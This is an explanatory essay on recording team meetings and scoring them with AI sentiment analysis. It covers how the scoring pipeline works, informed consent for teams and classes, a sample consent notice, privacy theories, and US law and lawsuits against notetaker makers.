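# Recording team meetings for sentiment analysis: consent, effects on behaviour and safeguards

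## How a team conversation becomes a sentiment score

Sentiment analysis uses software to label speech or text as positive, negative or neutral, or to give it a number on that scale. In software engineering, researchers first built such tools for written messages. *From Textual to Verbal Communication* (Herrmann and Klünder, 2021) describes a tool that analyses live meeting audio instead, and reports a trial on a student project meeting. Many AI notetakers, which record, transcribe and summarise meetings, now include the same function. Team members may see only the result, shown as three percentages beside the meeting notes.

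People disagree about whether anyone should score a team this way, and on what terms. Some think it is enough to tell people and get their agreement. Others answer that nobody can freely refuse a manager or a teacher. Some want to ban inferring emotions at work and in education, while others would allow it for a few limited uses. The process creates several kinds of data about a person, one after another, and an objection to one kind may not apply to the next.

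### From sound to score

The process starts with a recording. Many notetakers join a video call as an extra attendee or trigger a pop-up message, but other tools give no sign that they are recording. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) mentions personal devices that work separately from the meeting platform. According to Barry's *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?*, Slackbot, an assistant that Salesforce expanded in March 2026, captures sound from the user's own computer, so colleagues and clients on the call may get no notice. The resulting audio file contains each person's hesitations and loudness as well as their words. Whoever started the recording can usually play it back, and the supplier often stores a copy. Slack keeps the data of paying customers indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit.

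Software then works out who spoke when, a task called diarization. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies it to city council meetings and produces a list of segments, each with a start time, an end time and a speaker label. To decide which segments come from the same speaker, the program converts each voice to a row of numbers and groups similar rows. The open-source system described in *DiariZen Explained* (2026) uses 256 numbers per row.

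At this stage the labels may be anonymous, such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2". On a video call where everyone logs in separately, the platform can supply the names. When people in a room share one microphone, the system can recognise the same person next week only if it stores a numerical profile of their voice, called a voiceprint. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested systems of this kind in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* Most of them compare each new voice with a shared bank of voiceprints and, if nothing matches closely enough, create a new one from up to 30 seconds of speech, so nobody has to enrol beforehand. Voiceprints normally stay with the supplier, where the people they describe never see them.

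Systems credit words to the wrong speaker fairly often. The best system in that test, the researchers' own, averaged about 47 errors per 100 words, counting wrong, missing, extra and misattributed words. The conditions were hard (a single distant microphone, overlapping talk, added noise, a dinner party), and a call with separate logins is much easier. But the kind of error matters when each person is scored, because, as Vispute and colleagues point out, a misattributed word can credit someone with a commitment they never made, while a missing word only loses information.

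Next, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and the conversation becomes a table. In zoomGroupStats, a software package for researchers who study Zoom meetings, each row holds one utterance, with the speaker's name, the times and the words. An utterance is a stretch of talk that ends at a pause or when someone else begins. In *TIDES*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) followed 12 student teams at Korean universities for a semester and collected 75,971 utterances from about 110 hours of meetings. They also paid at least one member of each team to check the transcripts against the audio. A notetaker that delivers its recap seconds after the call leaves no time for this check.

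Anyone with access to transcripts that name the speakers can search for everything one colleague has said about the budget since January. Software can also calculate speaking statistics from the transcripts. Fireflies, which makes a notetaker, stores each speaker's word count, filler words, questions, longest monologue and speaking rate. Attendees can usually read the transcript, as can anyone they share it with and, depending on the settings, an administrator.

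Next, the software labels each utterance. The simpler method looks up words in a dictionary that gives them emotional values, and the other passes the whole utterance to a trained model. zoomGroupStats offers both, and its guide recommends the trained model as generally more valid. In the guide's sample output, the dictionary method gives a friendly chat message that invites questions and ends with thanks a point each for anger, disgust, fear and sadness. Some tools combine methods. *SEnti-Analyzer* (2022), built for software teams, runs each statement through four classifiers. Deepgram, which supplies speech software to developers, gives each segment a number from -1 to 1. Each method attaches a judgement to a named person's sentence, whether or not the judgement is accurate. In Fireflies, a user can click on a sentiment category to see the matching lines of the transcript, so a manager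 who sees "20% negative" can quickly find the remarks behind it.

In the last step, the software averages the labels. Each row includes a name and a meeting, so the same labels can be averaged by meeting, by person within a meeting, or by person across all meetings, and a date filter can limit the average to a month or quarter. This produces new information about a person, such as a score for how positive they were in March, that nobody stated in any of the meetings. A score can be based on very little speech. In the sample meeting that comes with zoomGroupStats, one participant speaks 242 of the 300 utterances and another speaks one, so the meeting's average would mostly describe the first person, and the second person's average would describe a single remark.

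### Ten utterances

In an invented meeting of a four-person team, Ana, the chair, welcomes everyone warmly and gives the launch date. Ben praises the demo, reports that the login page is live and promises the test results by the afternoon. Dev loves the new design and mentions a client meeting on Thursday. Chloe warns that a supplier may miss its deadline. Later she warns that the team has no backup if that happens, and offers to ring the supplier tomorrow.

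That makes ten utterances, and a reasonable classifier would label three positive, five neutral and two negative. If a positive utterance counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as -1, the team's score is (3 - 2)/10 = 0.1, slightly better than neutral. The individual scores come from the same labels:

| Person | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
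| Dev | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 2 | -0.67 |
| Team | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.10 |

Chloe has the lowest score by a wide margin, and the software has scored her correctly, because both of her warnings are negative sentences. They are also, arguably, the most useful things anyone said. If she had kept them to herself, her own score would have been 0 and the team's would have risen from 0.1 to 3/8, or about 0.38. If the supplier problem takes a month to settle and she raises it in the same way every week, her monthly average will still be -0.67, and a manager who looks only at the dashboard will see nothing about the supplier.

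Products and studies calculate the score in different ways. According to AWS documentation, Amazon's call-centre software counts how many of a customer's turns were positive, neutral and negative. *Meetings and Mood* (2022), a study of student software projects, used only the positive and negative percentages, on the assumption that neutral statements do not shift a team's mood. Both methods count Chloe's warnings as negative.

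### Words, voices and faces

Everything in that example came from the words. The transcript would be the same whether Chloe spoke calmly or in a panic. Other tools try to infer what a person feels from bodily signals, such as the sound of the voice or facial movements. This is usually called emotion recognition.

Analysing words raises different ethical questions from analysing voices or faces. People more or less choose their words and have already shared them with the room, but they have much less control over a shaking voice or a glance away from the screen. A reading of the voice or face is also a claim about the person's state of mind, which they may have been trying to keep to themselves, rather than about a sentence they said. The law makes the same distinction. The European Union's ban on emotion inference at work and in education covers biometric data such as faces and voices, but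 not analysis of text alone.

Text analysis and voice analysis are harder to separate in practice. A system that scores only the transcript may still use voiceprints to tell speakers apart, so it can hold biometric data without inferring any emotion from it. If the audio is kept, someone can run it through a voice-analysis tool later. The terminology also blurs the distinction. Fireflies describes its percentages as a breakdown of "conversation tone" but attributes its statistics to natural-language processing, the analysis of language.

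### What the products report, and to whom

According to Zoom's *Insights*, a guide to its quality-management product for call centres, the sentiment score is based on the content of the transcript, not on vocal tone or volume. A score of 50 is neutral, and the software explains each rating in a sentence or two. Supervisors can track an agent's sentiment over time alongside talking speed and filler words. Administrators decide which range counts as "needs improvement" and can switch sentiment analysis off for the whole account.

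Fireflies sells to teams of all kinds. According to its guide, updated in July 2026, it reports positive, neutral and negative shares for each meeting. On business plans, a dashboard also shows these shares for each teammate and compares each metric with the previous period. Ordinary members see figures for their own meetings, while a team administrator sees everyone's. Users can export the figures to a spreadsheet.

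Read AI's *What is the Read Score?* explains that the company's sentiment measure draws on what people say and on their facial expressions, head movements and body language. Its engagement measure adds the pitch, volume and intonation of the voice and each person's share of the talking. The two measures are combined into a score for the meeting and one for each participant, where anything above 80 is good and anything below 70 is poor. High engagement amplifies sentiment, so the combined score can be higher than either measure. In the company's example, sentiment of 88 and engagement of 89 produce a score of 92. Users can turn all of these scores off in their account settings.

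Read AI's *Meeting metrics* states that scores for meetings in the EU and the UK use "verbal cues only", with no analysis of faces or video. This wording does not make clear whether the scores still use pitch and volume.

By default, Read AI does not share a member's reports with the rest of the team, but an administrator can share them with the team's managers or with everyone on the team. Read AI's *How do I access all reports in my workspace?* describes another setting, off by default, that lets selected owners and administrators view and edit every report that workspace members own.

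In March 2026, by contrast, Microsoft stopped its Copilot assistant from answering any user's questions about the emotions of people in a Teams meeting. Until then, Copilot answered them unless an administrator had restricted a particular group of users, and that restriction was off by default. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026) links the change to Microsoft's principles on responsible AI, which it describes as blocking output that evaluates workers' performance or judges human emotion. Copilot now declines, for example, to say which participant made the most positive contribution.

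### What people want the scores for

Suppliers mostly pitch the scores to employers as an aid to coaching. Radhakrishnan, in *Fireflies Feature Focus*, suggests that human-resources staff use silences, talk patterns and sentiment to identify who needs training in skills such as listening and empathy. Radhakrishnan also recommends using the wider set of conversation metrics to identify high- and low-performing sales staff, and using filler words and monologues to screen job candidates.

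A sentiment score can be used developmentally, by giving results to the people measured so that they can learn from them, or evaluatively, by using the results to judge, reward, grade or discipline people. For example, a screen that lets a manager compare teammates in order to coach them can also be used to rank them.

Teachers have a similar choice. The introduction to zoomGroupStats mentions that the package can supplement an instructor's judgement of class participation, which counts towards the grade in many courses.

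Herrmann and Klünder hoped to give development teams feedback, and eventually to detect destructive behaviour that could endanger a project. Lee and colleagues wanted data to teach language models how groups take turns and divide up roles. A university ethics board approved their study, and the students who took part attended a briefing beforehand. Each team received 500,000 won (about $325), and the researchers removed personal information from the transcripts.

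### Why talk is different from email

Employers can already search work email, but *Recorded Work Meetings and Algorithmic Tools*, by Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann, gives three reasons why recording meetings is different. Employees have generally expected conversation to stay private, and they disclose much more in it than in writing, which they plan and filter. Recording also captures far more of what people say to one another at work. And software can now analyse tone of voice, expressions and the transcript together. The first two points come from earlier research and general observation. Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann also interviewed 50 professionals in the United States, China and Germany in 2020. This was a narrower source, because the interviewees were early adopters of technology who had held management roles, but one of their most common reactions was that recording makes people less candid.

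In the meeting, Chloe was thinking aloud about a supplier to three people she knew. If she had written her warning in an email instead, she could have softened it, thought about who might forward it and perhaps decided not to send it.

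## What informed consent requires when a whole team is recorded

A team that wants to record and score its conversations has to ask each member first. The most developed account of how to ask comes from research ethics, where informed consent means agreement that a person gives freely, for a stated purpose, understanding what will happen and able to withdraw. The usual starting point is the Belmont Report, a statement of principles that a US national commission issued in 1979 and that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*. It divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Common Rule, a US regulation on research with people, turns those ideas into a list of what researchers must tell each participant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019).

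Neither text binds a company that switches on a notetaker for an ordinary meeting. The commission was writing about research, which it defined as work designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. It contrasted research with practice, which a professional carries out solely for the good of a patient or client. A manager who scores a team is usually doing neither, because nobody is testing a hypothesis and the score benefits the employer at least as much as the person scored. That is arguably a reason to ask for more care than a patient gets.

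### The elements, applied to a scored meeting

The Common Rule requires researchers to explain the purpose, the procedures, how long participation will last, the foreseeable risks and benefits, how confidential records will be, and whom to contact. The points most likely to help someone decide must come first. A pop-up announcing that a recording has started gives none of this information. In a scored meeting, the procedures include assigning words to speakers, labelling the words and averaging the labels. Getting a low score for raising a problem, a risk Chloe ran, is one of the foreseeable risks.

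In *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?*, Blanche (2026) argues that everyone in a meeting should know about the recording, understand what will happen to their data and feel fully confident that opting out is acceptable. Blanche, who works in AI ethics, opens meetings by naming the companies whose systems the notetaker relies on, promising that the data will not train AI models, and offering to take notes by hand instead. This is a good request for note-taking, but if the same tool also scored tone, the request would have to mention the scoring too, since that is the part people are most likely to mind.

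The University of Dundee's *Recording meetings Data Protection guidance* (2024) says that staff who record meetings should also state who will have access and for how long, preferably in the invitation, because Microsoft Teams does not always make a recording obvious. The guidance adds that people can use a recording to support an allegation of bullying or unfair treatment, and that freedom-of-information law applies to it. An organiser therefore cannot honestly promise that nobody else will ever hear it.

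Telling people how they will be recorded doesn't ensure that they understand it. Jin, Echeverria and colleagues (2024), in *FATE in MMLA*, interviewed 14 nursing students at Monash University in Australia, where a compulsory course recorded teams of four during simulated hospital emergencies. The students wore headset microphones and position sensors, and teachers then showed each team charts of who had spoken to whom and what kind of talk it was. All 14 knew that they could opt out, but only five had read the whole explanatory statement, which was just over two pages long. Eleven tried to explain how the system produced the charts, but many of them were guessing, and some thought that researchers made the charts by hand. This is a small group of volunteers, but they had used the charts a week earlier and the interviewer had just reviewed the charts with them, so their classmates probably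 understood no more than they did.

The commission made researchers responsible for checking that people have understood, if necessary with an oral or written test. Jin and colleagues also want researchers to measure understanding and to treat consent as a matter of degree. A check for a scored meeting could be very short, perhaps asking who will see the scores and whether a sentence warning about a late supplier counts as negative.

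Consent also has to be voluntary. The Belmont Report rules out coercion through overt threats and undue influence through excessive or improper rewards. It warns particularly about pressure from people in authority, especially those who can impose sanctions, but states that no exact line can be drawn between persuasion and undue influence. The Common Rule also requires that people have a proper opportunity to discuss and consider the request. A pop-up at the start of a meeting gives them a few seconds to decide, in front of their colleagues and with their boss waiting. European data protection law treats employees' consent with caution for much the same reason.

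### Recording, scoring and appraisal need separate answers

Consent covers only the purpose and procedure that the organiser described. Suppose Ana asks to record a meeting so that an absent colleague can catch up on the discussion about a supplier. Chloe has a good reason to agree, and nothing in the request prompts her to think about her tone. Scoring the recording for sentiment then adds a new procedure, new information about Chloe and a new audience. A manager who opens the dashboard learns that she scored -0.67, a use of the recording that she had no chance to consider when she agreed.

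Analysis can also let a teacher or manager detect things they could not get from a transcript. *ArguScale* (2026) describes a system that lets an instructor monitor many student discussions at once and uses the sound of the speech to mark moments of hesitation. In a laboratory test, ten people using the full system rated their ability to identify hesitant students at 4.7 out of 7, while ten others who saw only information about the content of the discussion rated theirs at 2.3. A student might be happy for a teacher to read the discussion but not want the teacher to know where they hesitated.

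People seem to react to the measurement itself, even when they like the service it supports. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, showed 132 Australian university students videos of imaginary teaching software. When the software simply offered hints, students rated the anxiety it would cause at 2.2 on a five-point scale. When the hints depended on a camera tracking their gaze or facial expression, they rated it at 3.9. The scenarios were hypothetical and involved cameras, not speech, so the size of the increase may not carry over to sentiment scores based on transcripts. Still, people who want meeting notes may object to other things the notetaker does.

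Research and appraisal differ even more. Researchers normally promise to keep results confidential and to make sure that taking part doesn't affect a person's job or grade. Reusing research scores for appraisal breaks the promise that led people to agree, because an appraisal attaches results to a name so that they can have an effect. All 14 students in the Monash interviews had let the researchers keep their data, but eight thought it would be unfair to use the charts for assessment, five would accept it on certain conditions, and only one supported it without reservation.

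Some researchers rule out using their recordings to appraise people. *GroupAffect-4* (2026) presents recordings of ten four-person groups who gave written consent to every kind of measurement used, including audio, eye tracking and bodily signals. Its documentation describes the data as unsuitable for individual scoring, automated personnel evaluation or surveillance.

Data collected for another purpose can also be reused for research. At Bar-Ilan University in Israel, an AI model examined the students on a course, who knew about this and about the camera in the room. The research came later. According to *Explain Your Code* (2026), the university's ethics board approved it retrospectively and waived individual consent because the researchers anonymised the data before analysing it. They did not use the camera recordings, which the course staff kept for a week. Waiving consent seems defensible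 for exam records and survey answers, but it would be harder to defend for a team's conversation, because teammates can recognise one another's remarks without any names. The University of Dundee expects anyone proposing research on an existing meeting recording to inform every participant first, though it does not say that the researcher must ask permission.

One remedy is to ask about each use separately. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) describes a consent form on which students chose whether to wear particular sensors and whether to appear in audio and video recordings. This works well for someone giving a talk alone, but less well in a meeting, where one person's answer determines what happens to everyone.

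### One refusal in a team of eight

Suppose that each of eight team members would freely agree to a recording with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all eight agree is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so about 57% of such teams include at least one person who would rather not be recorded. The probability of exactly one objector is 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.38, so about two-thirds of the teams with any objection have only one objector.

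If one person in a team of eight objects to being recorded, they have to stop something their seven colleagues are happy with, usually by speaking up at the start of a meeting. Many will go along with the recording instead, and the organiser will count eight agreements, though only seven were freely given. Some US states legally require all-party consent to record a private conversation, which gives each person a veto but doesn't make it less awkward to use.

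The 0.9 probability that each person is willing is only an illustration, and teammates' views are unlikely to be independent. If they always thought alike, the whole team would agree 90% of the time. But someone who goes along with the group looks the same as someone who shares its opinion. If teammates decided independently, each person would need a 0.987 probability of being willing for 90% of eight-person teams to agree freely. If every team in a company always agrees, either the staff are unusually comfortable with being recorded or some of them did not consent freely.

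An organiser can reduce the pressure to agree by asking privately and in advance, treating a single no as final and announcing only the result. The default for people who do not reply also matters. At Monash, the teaching team wanted an opt-out system, which kept students in unless they objected, and 11 of the 14 students interviewed preferred it, mostly because it was easy. One of them had not read the statement because it was too long and probably would not have taken part if they had needed to opt in, which is hard to call informed consent. Blanche recommends opting in as the default. In a team, this can also let people object without identifying themselves. If the recording goes ahead only when everyone has replied yes, an objector can choose not to reply, and nobody can tell them apart from a colleague who forgot.

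### Absent people, and words that stay in the recording

Chloe's warning was about a supplier who was not in the meeting. In a longer conversation, somebody will mention that a colleague is off sick or that a client is impossible to deal with. The people mentioned have not consented and will probably never see a notice, yet anyone with the transcript can search it for their names. Blanche does not use a notetaker for sensitive conversations or when people share confidential data, and a team can also pause the recording. Editing the recording afterwards helps less, because removing names does not remove every identifying detail. For the dataset of student oral presentations, researchers replaced the names they detected in the audio with silence, but in a team meeting a phrase such as "our manager" would identify someone too.

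Withdrawal raises a similar problem. Under the Common Rule, participants can stop at any time without penalty. Stopping a team recording is simple enough, although it stops for everyone. Deleting what one person has already said is much harder. Someone could cut Chloe's three remarks from the transcript, but if Ana had thanked her for offering to ring the supplier, the reply would still reveal what Chloe said. The summary may have been emailed to four people, and Chloe's voice may overlap with other people's in the audio. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026), which presents software for picking out a teacher's speech, warns that errors can leave students' speech in the filtered version and that the teacher remains identifiable.

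Deletion also changes the team score, which covers people who have not withdrawn. Without Chloe, the invented meeting has seven utterances, three positive and four neutral, and the team's score rises from 0.10 to 3/7, or 0.43. Anyone who kept the old figures can work out her score. The ten original labels added up to 1 and the remaining seven add up to 3, so her three added up to -2, an average of -0.67. To remove Chloe's score, the organiser would have to delete the old team score as well.

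Gaps in the data can also mislead readers of the results. One Monash student complained that a teammate was missing from a chart. Another pointed to a nurse who appeared to have spoken only to the patient. The students attributed such gaps to missing data or technical faults, but a team member's withdrawal could leave the same kind of gap.

Separate microphones make it easier to remove one person's data because each person has their own audio track, although a microphone can still pick up the person in the next chair. The Monash researchers recorded everyone and, straight after the session, deleted the position and audio data of students who had opted out. This kept the class running smoothly, but it meant recording people who had refused. The alternative is to delete the recording of the whole meeting whenever one person withdraws, which removes everything that person said but also loses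 the other members' data. The organiser has to choose one approach before the first meeting and tell people which.

### When the team is a class

Most research on recording small groups of students belongs to multimodal learning analytics, a field that combines sound, video, position and other sensor data to study how people learn. The field has been slow to address consent. *The ethical implications of using Multimodal Learning Analytics*, a thesis that includes a systematic review of the field, found that earlier work gave ethics little consideration. *Interactive Workshop*, which concerns recordings of several students at once, lists consent frameworks among the things researchers still badly need. Students surveyed by Han and colleagues were most concerned about systems introduced without their consent or a way to opt out, and they ranked autonomy and privacy above the possible benefits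 to their learning. The researchers recommend dynamic consent, which lets people revise their choices as a project goes on.

A teacher who is also the researcher can influence whether students consent, because the teacher grades them and needs them to agree. The best protection is for somebody else to ask for consent and hold the answers. In *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), the lead researcher taught neither of the courses studied. Teaching went ahead for all students whether or not they agreed to research use, and their decision did not affect their standing in the course. The separation was incomplete, since another researcher had been a teaching assistant early in the study.

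Limiting recordings to research use does not fully protect students if their instructor can still open the files. *Walking through Discussions* (2026) reports a trial in which microphones recorded student groups in two real courses. The students gave informed consent, and the researchers used the audio, transcripts and voiceprints only for research, but the instructor had access to all three. An instructor who heard a student call the course a waste of time could not easily forget it when marking.

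Course credit can make being recorded effectively compulsory. If students can earn extra marks only by agreeing to be recorded, those who refuse miss out on marks, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that declining should carry no penalty. A teacher can offer another task that takes the same effort and earns the same credit. Payment raises a similar problem when it goes to a team as a whole, as it did when Lee and colleagues paid each student team in their study a fixed sum, because one person's refusal could cost teammates their share. Paying individuals avoids this only if the others can still earn their money after one person declines.

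Grading is different because a teacher who grades a discussion is setting a course requirement, and presenting it as a choice would mislead students. The teacher should announce the requirement in the syllabus, explain how the marking works and defend the measure as fair. One Monash student warned that a reader of the charts might assume that the person with the largest circle, who had talked the most, deserved a higher grade than quieter teammates who were busy with other tasks.

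Students also depend on one another. They often share a mark, and they may not have chosen their team. A student who blocks a recording that the others want still needs them to finish their parts of the project. So the alternative has to be a real one that works for the whole group. *ArguScale* recorded discussions in three classes, with 85, 35 and 34 students. A researcher explained the study, showed students the ethics approval and told them that their grades would not be affected. Those who declined did the same activity in ordinary Zoom, so they missed none of the teaching. But students had to decide during class, just after their instructor had introduced the researchers.

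It is better to ask for consent before the teams are formed. If 36 students in a class of 40 are willing to be recorded and the teacher forms eight teams of five at random, on average only four or five teams will consist entirely of willing students. If a researcher asks first and groups students by their answers, seven teams can. But everyone can then guess why the eighth team has no microphone. The researcher can make the reason less obvious by also leaving one or two willing teams unrecorded.

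### What an ethics board checks

Universities normally send research with people to an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, which reviews the risks and the consent procedure. Under the Common Rule, the board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver and the participants' rights and welfare do not suffer. The inconvenience of asking a class of 40 for consent is not enough to justify a waiver.

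Some classroom research is exempt from the Common Rule. *Exemptions 45 CFR 46.104*, from the US military medical research command MRDC, quotes the exemption, which covers research in ordinary educational settings on "normal educational practices" that are unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn required content or the assessment of their teachers. Fresno State's *Educational Settings Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines such practices as established teaching methods, curriculum content and commonly accepted ways of managing a classroom. Group discussion clearly qualifies, but software that scores the tone of each student's remarks is hard to describe as established. A researcher should therefore not assume that an exemption for studying the discussion also covers scoring it.

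The gap is larger outside research. A teacher who scores discussions for a paper will usually have to deal with an ethics board, but one who uses the same scores only to run the course may not, even though this use could affect students more. The Belmont Report partly addresses this by recommending that practitioners make radically new procedures the subject of formal research at an early stage, to find out whether they are safe and effective.

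*When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning* (2026) used records from an online course that monitored learners by camera and microphone. To take part, learners had to accept the monitoring when they enrolled and give access to both devices. The researchers relied on that agreement for their study and state openly that no ethics board reviewed it. However, learners who must accept monitoring to take a course have not made a separate decision about research.

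### A notice for five students

In a hypothetical study, teams of five students meet for an hour each week, for ten weeks, to build an app for a course. Dr Lind, who does not teach them, wants to study how the tone of their conversation changes as the deadline approaches. If each student has a 90% chance of agreeing to be recorded, all five members of a team will agree only 59% of the time. About two teams in five would therefore need to work without a recording, and the course has to be just as good for them.

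The University of Oxford advises researchers to ask first whether they need to record at all, and whether sound alone would be enough. Sound would be enough for this study because it scores only words. If the students join from separate computers, the software can tell them apart without voiceprints. Dr Lind sends the notice a week before the first meeting, explains it in person while the teacher is out of the room, collects the answers privately and asks again in week five. The notice could read as follows.

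> We would like to record your team's ten weekly meetings and use software to score how positive or negative the conversation is, so that we can learn how student teams talk as a deadline approaches. You do not have to agree. Your teacher will not see your answer, and it will not affect your mark. If we do not record your team, you will do the same project with the same help and the same marking. The study may not benefit you, and we are not offering payment or course credit. We will record sound only. Software will turn it into text and label each remark positive, neutral or negative, using only the words. It will not analyse your voice or store a voiceprint. We will calculate one score per meeting for the whole team and none for individuals. The software makes mistakes, and it may count a useful warning as negative. You may feel less free to speak. We will take names out of the transcripts,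 but your teammates could still recognise what you said. Only Dr Lind and one assistant will use the recordings, transcripts and scores. We will not give them to your teacher or use them for grades, discipline or references. The transcription company may not keep your data or train its products on it. We will delete each recording within two weeks, though it will stay recoverable for another 30 days, and we will delete the transcripts after two years. Until then, the university might have to release them for a formal complaint or a legal request. We are asking you three separate questions. May we record and transcribe your meetings for this study? May we score them? May other researchers use the transcripts later, without names? If anyone says no to a question or does not answer it, we will not do that for your team, and we will not say whose answer decided it. Anyone can pause the recording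 at any time without giving a reason, and we ask you to pause it before you discuss someone who is not there. You can change your mind at any point, and we will stop recording your team. We cannot cleanly remove one person's words, so if you ask before 30 June, we will delete the whole recording, transcript and score of any meeting you attended. After that date, we will have combined the scores with those of other teams and cannot take them out. You can send questions to Dr Lind and complaints to the university's ethics board, which has approved this study.

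## The case that notice and agreement are enough

Few managers would send a notice as long as Dr Lind's before a weekly catch-up, and some people think they shouldn't have to. They argue that it is enough for the organiser to say clearly that software will record and score the meeting and to give everyone a chance to object, because anyone who then stays and talks has chosen to be recorded and scored.

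Supporters of this view start from the idea that adults can weigh benefits and drawbacks for themselves. Chloe knows better than an ethics board whether she minds a record of what she says about a supplier. She may accept a low sentiment score in exchange for a transcript proving that she raised the problem first. If her employer banned recording to protect her, she would avoid the score but lose the transcript.

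People who usually miss out may gain the most from a record. Someone who was off sick can read what the team decided. A colleague whose idea was credited to someone louder can point to the line in the transcript, and speaking times can show that one person barely spoke. Many of the professionals Cardon and colleagues interviewed thought such tools could make working relationships more honest and inclusive, although many others expected them to do damage.

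A record can also help the weaker side in a dispute. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes the case of Lindsay Waninger, a scientist whose employer dismissed her in February 2025 during a remote meeting with three colleagues. Fireflies transcribed the meeting and afterwards gave her the transcript, including what the others said after she left. One of them hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Her former colleagues had presumably forgotten that the software was still running, so the case also suggests that people may not keep a recording in mind for a whole meeting.

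Objecting doesn't have to be awkward. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News lists polite ways to do it, such as citing a company policy against recording, or offering to take notes and share a recap. The announcement can be short. Faegre Drinker's *Permission to Record* (2025) advises hosts to tell everyone that an AI assistant is in use, what it will produce and what its limitations are.

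### Two theories of privacy

Cardon and colleagues take two theories of privacy from the ethicist Kirsten Martin that help to explain this position. On the access view, people give up their privacy in anything they share voluntarily. Chloe told three colleagues that a supplier might be late, so she has no complaint if one of them repeats it, writes it down or puts it through software. On the control view, people are entitled to decide who receives information about them, and they give up their privacy when they agree to share that information, for example by accepting a company's terms. Chloe therefore keeps her claim to privacy until she agrees, and has no claim after that.

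The access view is most convincing when everyone knows about the recording. It is less so when someone records secretly, because Chloe chose to tell Ana, Ben and Dev, not a software company. It is also harder to apply to scores, because she shared her warning about the supplier but never her average score for March.

The control view can deal with both problems by requiring the organiser to ask. Its weakness is that very little can count as agreement. According to one of the lawsuits against Fireflies, the company's terms treat using the service as consent to store recordings of "any or all" meetings that the user joins. Someone who clicked "I agree" in January has, on paper, agreed to the storage of a November conversation whose subject nobody could have predicted. Cardon and colleagues reject both views, partly because companies often make their consent forms deliberately hard to follow.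 They would rather have employers work out the rules with their staff.

### What US law requires

Federal law is closer to the access view. The Wiretap Act, which Congress updated in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, prohibits intentionally intercepting the contents of calls and electronic communications, but generally allows it if one party consents. If Ana turns on a notetaker, her consent is enough under this rule, even if the other three haven't given theirs.

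One person's consent does not count, however, if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy. The Act also has an exception for the ordinary course of business, which can permit analysis without consent from the person on the other end. Inside Class Actions' *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* reports that a federal court in Illinois applied this exception to Heartland Dental, which had used an AI platform to analyse calls without the callers' agreement.

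California is closer to the control view. Its Invasion of Privacy Act requires all-party consent to record a confidential conversation, so Ana would need Ben, Chloe and Dev to agree. O'Connell points out in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that a notetaker that never stores audio can still break a separate rule against intercepting a conversation while it is taking place, because the transcription is itself the interception. People can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. If a court counted each person in each meeting as a separate violation, ten meetings with three people who had not agreed would come to $150,000. When a call includes people in several states, the safest course is to follow the strictest rule that might apply.

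Illinois has the most detailed consent rule, but it covers only biometric data. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, before a company stores someone's voiceprint, it must tell them in writing that it will do so, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying voiceprints once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

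Companies dispute when a voice recording becomes a voiceprint. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* discusses a suit in which Meta argued that the Illinois law does not cover mere voice recordings and that it had never used the plaintiff's recordings to identify her. The judge refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial.

None of these rules singles out sentiment scores. If everyone in Ana's team agrees to a recording, and the software identifies speakers by login instead of voice, it seems she can have the transcript scored for sentiment without asking again.

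### The lawsuits against notetaker makers

Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, trace the suits against notetaker companies to earlier ones over AI tools in call centres. In those cases, courts had to decide whether an outside company that analyses a call is a separate listener or an extension of the business the customer rang. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a ruling of November 2025 against Invoca, whose software turns customers' calls into dashboards and searchable transcripts. The judge let the California claims proceed, but noted that courts disagree about whether a supplier must use the data for its own purposes to count as a separate listener, or whether being able to do so is enough.

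The same question matters in a meeting. If a notetaker is only Ana's tool, its maker can argue that nobody eavesdropped, because Ana was part of the conversation. That defence is much weaker if the maker is an outsider with its own use for the data.

Five companies have faced suits of this kind over meeting or conversation software:

| Company | Whose consent is in dispute | Where the case stands |
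|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai | People in meetings where someone else used Otter | A judge let the main claims proceed in August 2026 |
| Fireflies | In the Illinois suits, people whose voiceprints it allegedly took | No ruling on the merits by mid-August 2026 |
| Granola | Other people on a user's call | No ruling reported by October 2026 |
| SoundHound | A customer who phoned a restaurant | No ruling reported by October 2026 |
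| Google | Users of Gmail, Chat and Meet | A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 and the plaintiffs amended it |

The Otter litigation combines four suits from August and September 2025. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 in which another participant was using Otter's notetaker. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), he alleges that the notetaker asks only the host for permission, and doesn't ask at all if the host has linked their Otter account to the meeting platform. Otter can email attendees before a meeting, but this setting is off by default. In its privacy policy, Otter instead tells account holders to make sure they have permission from co-workers and others. Brewer also alleges that nobody told him Otter would use the conversation to train its speech recognition.

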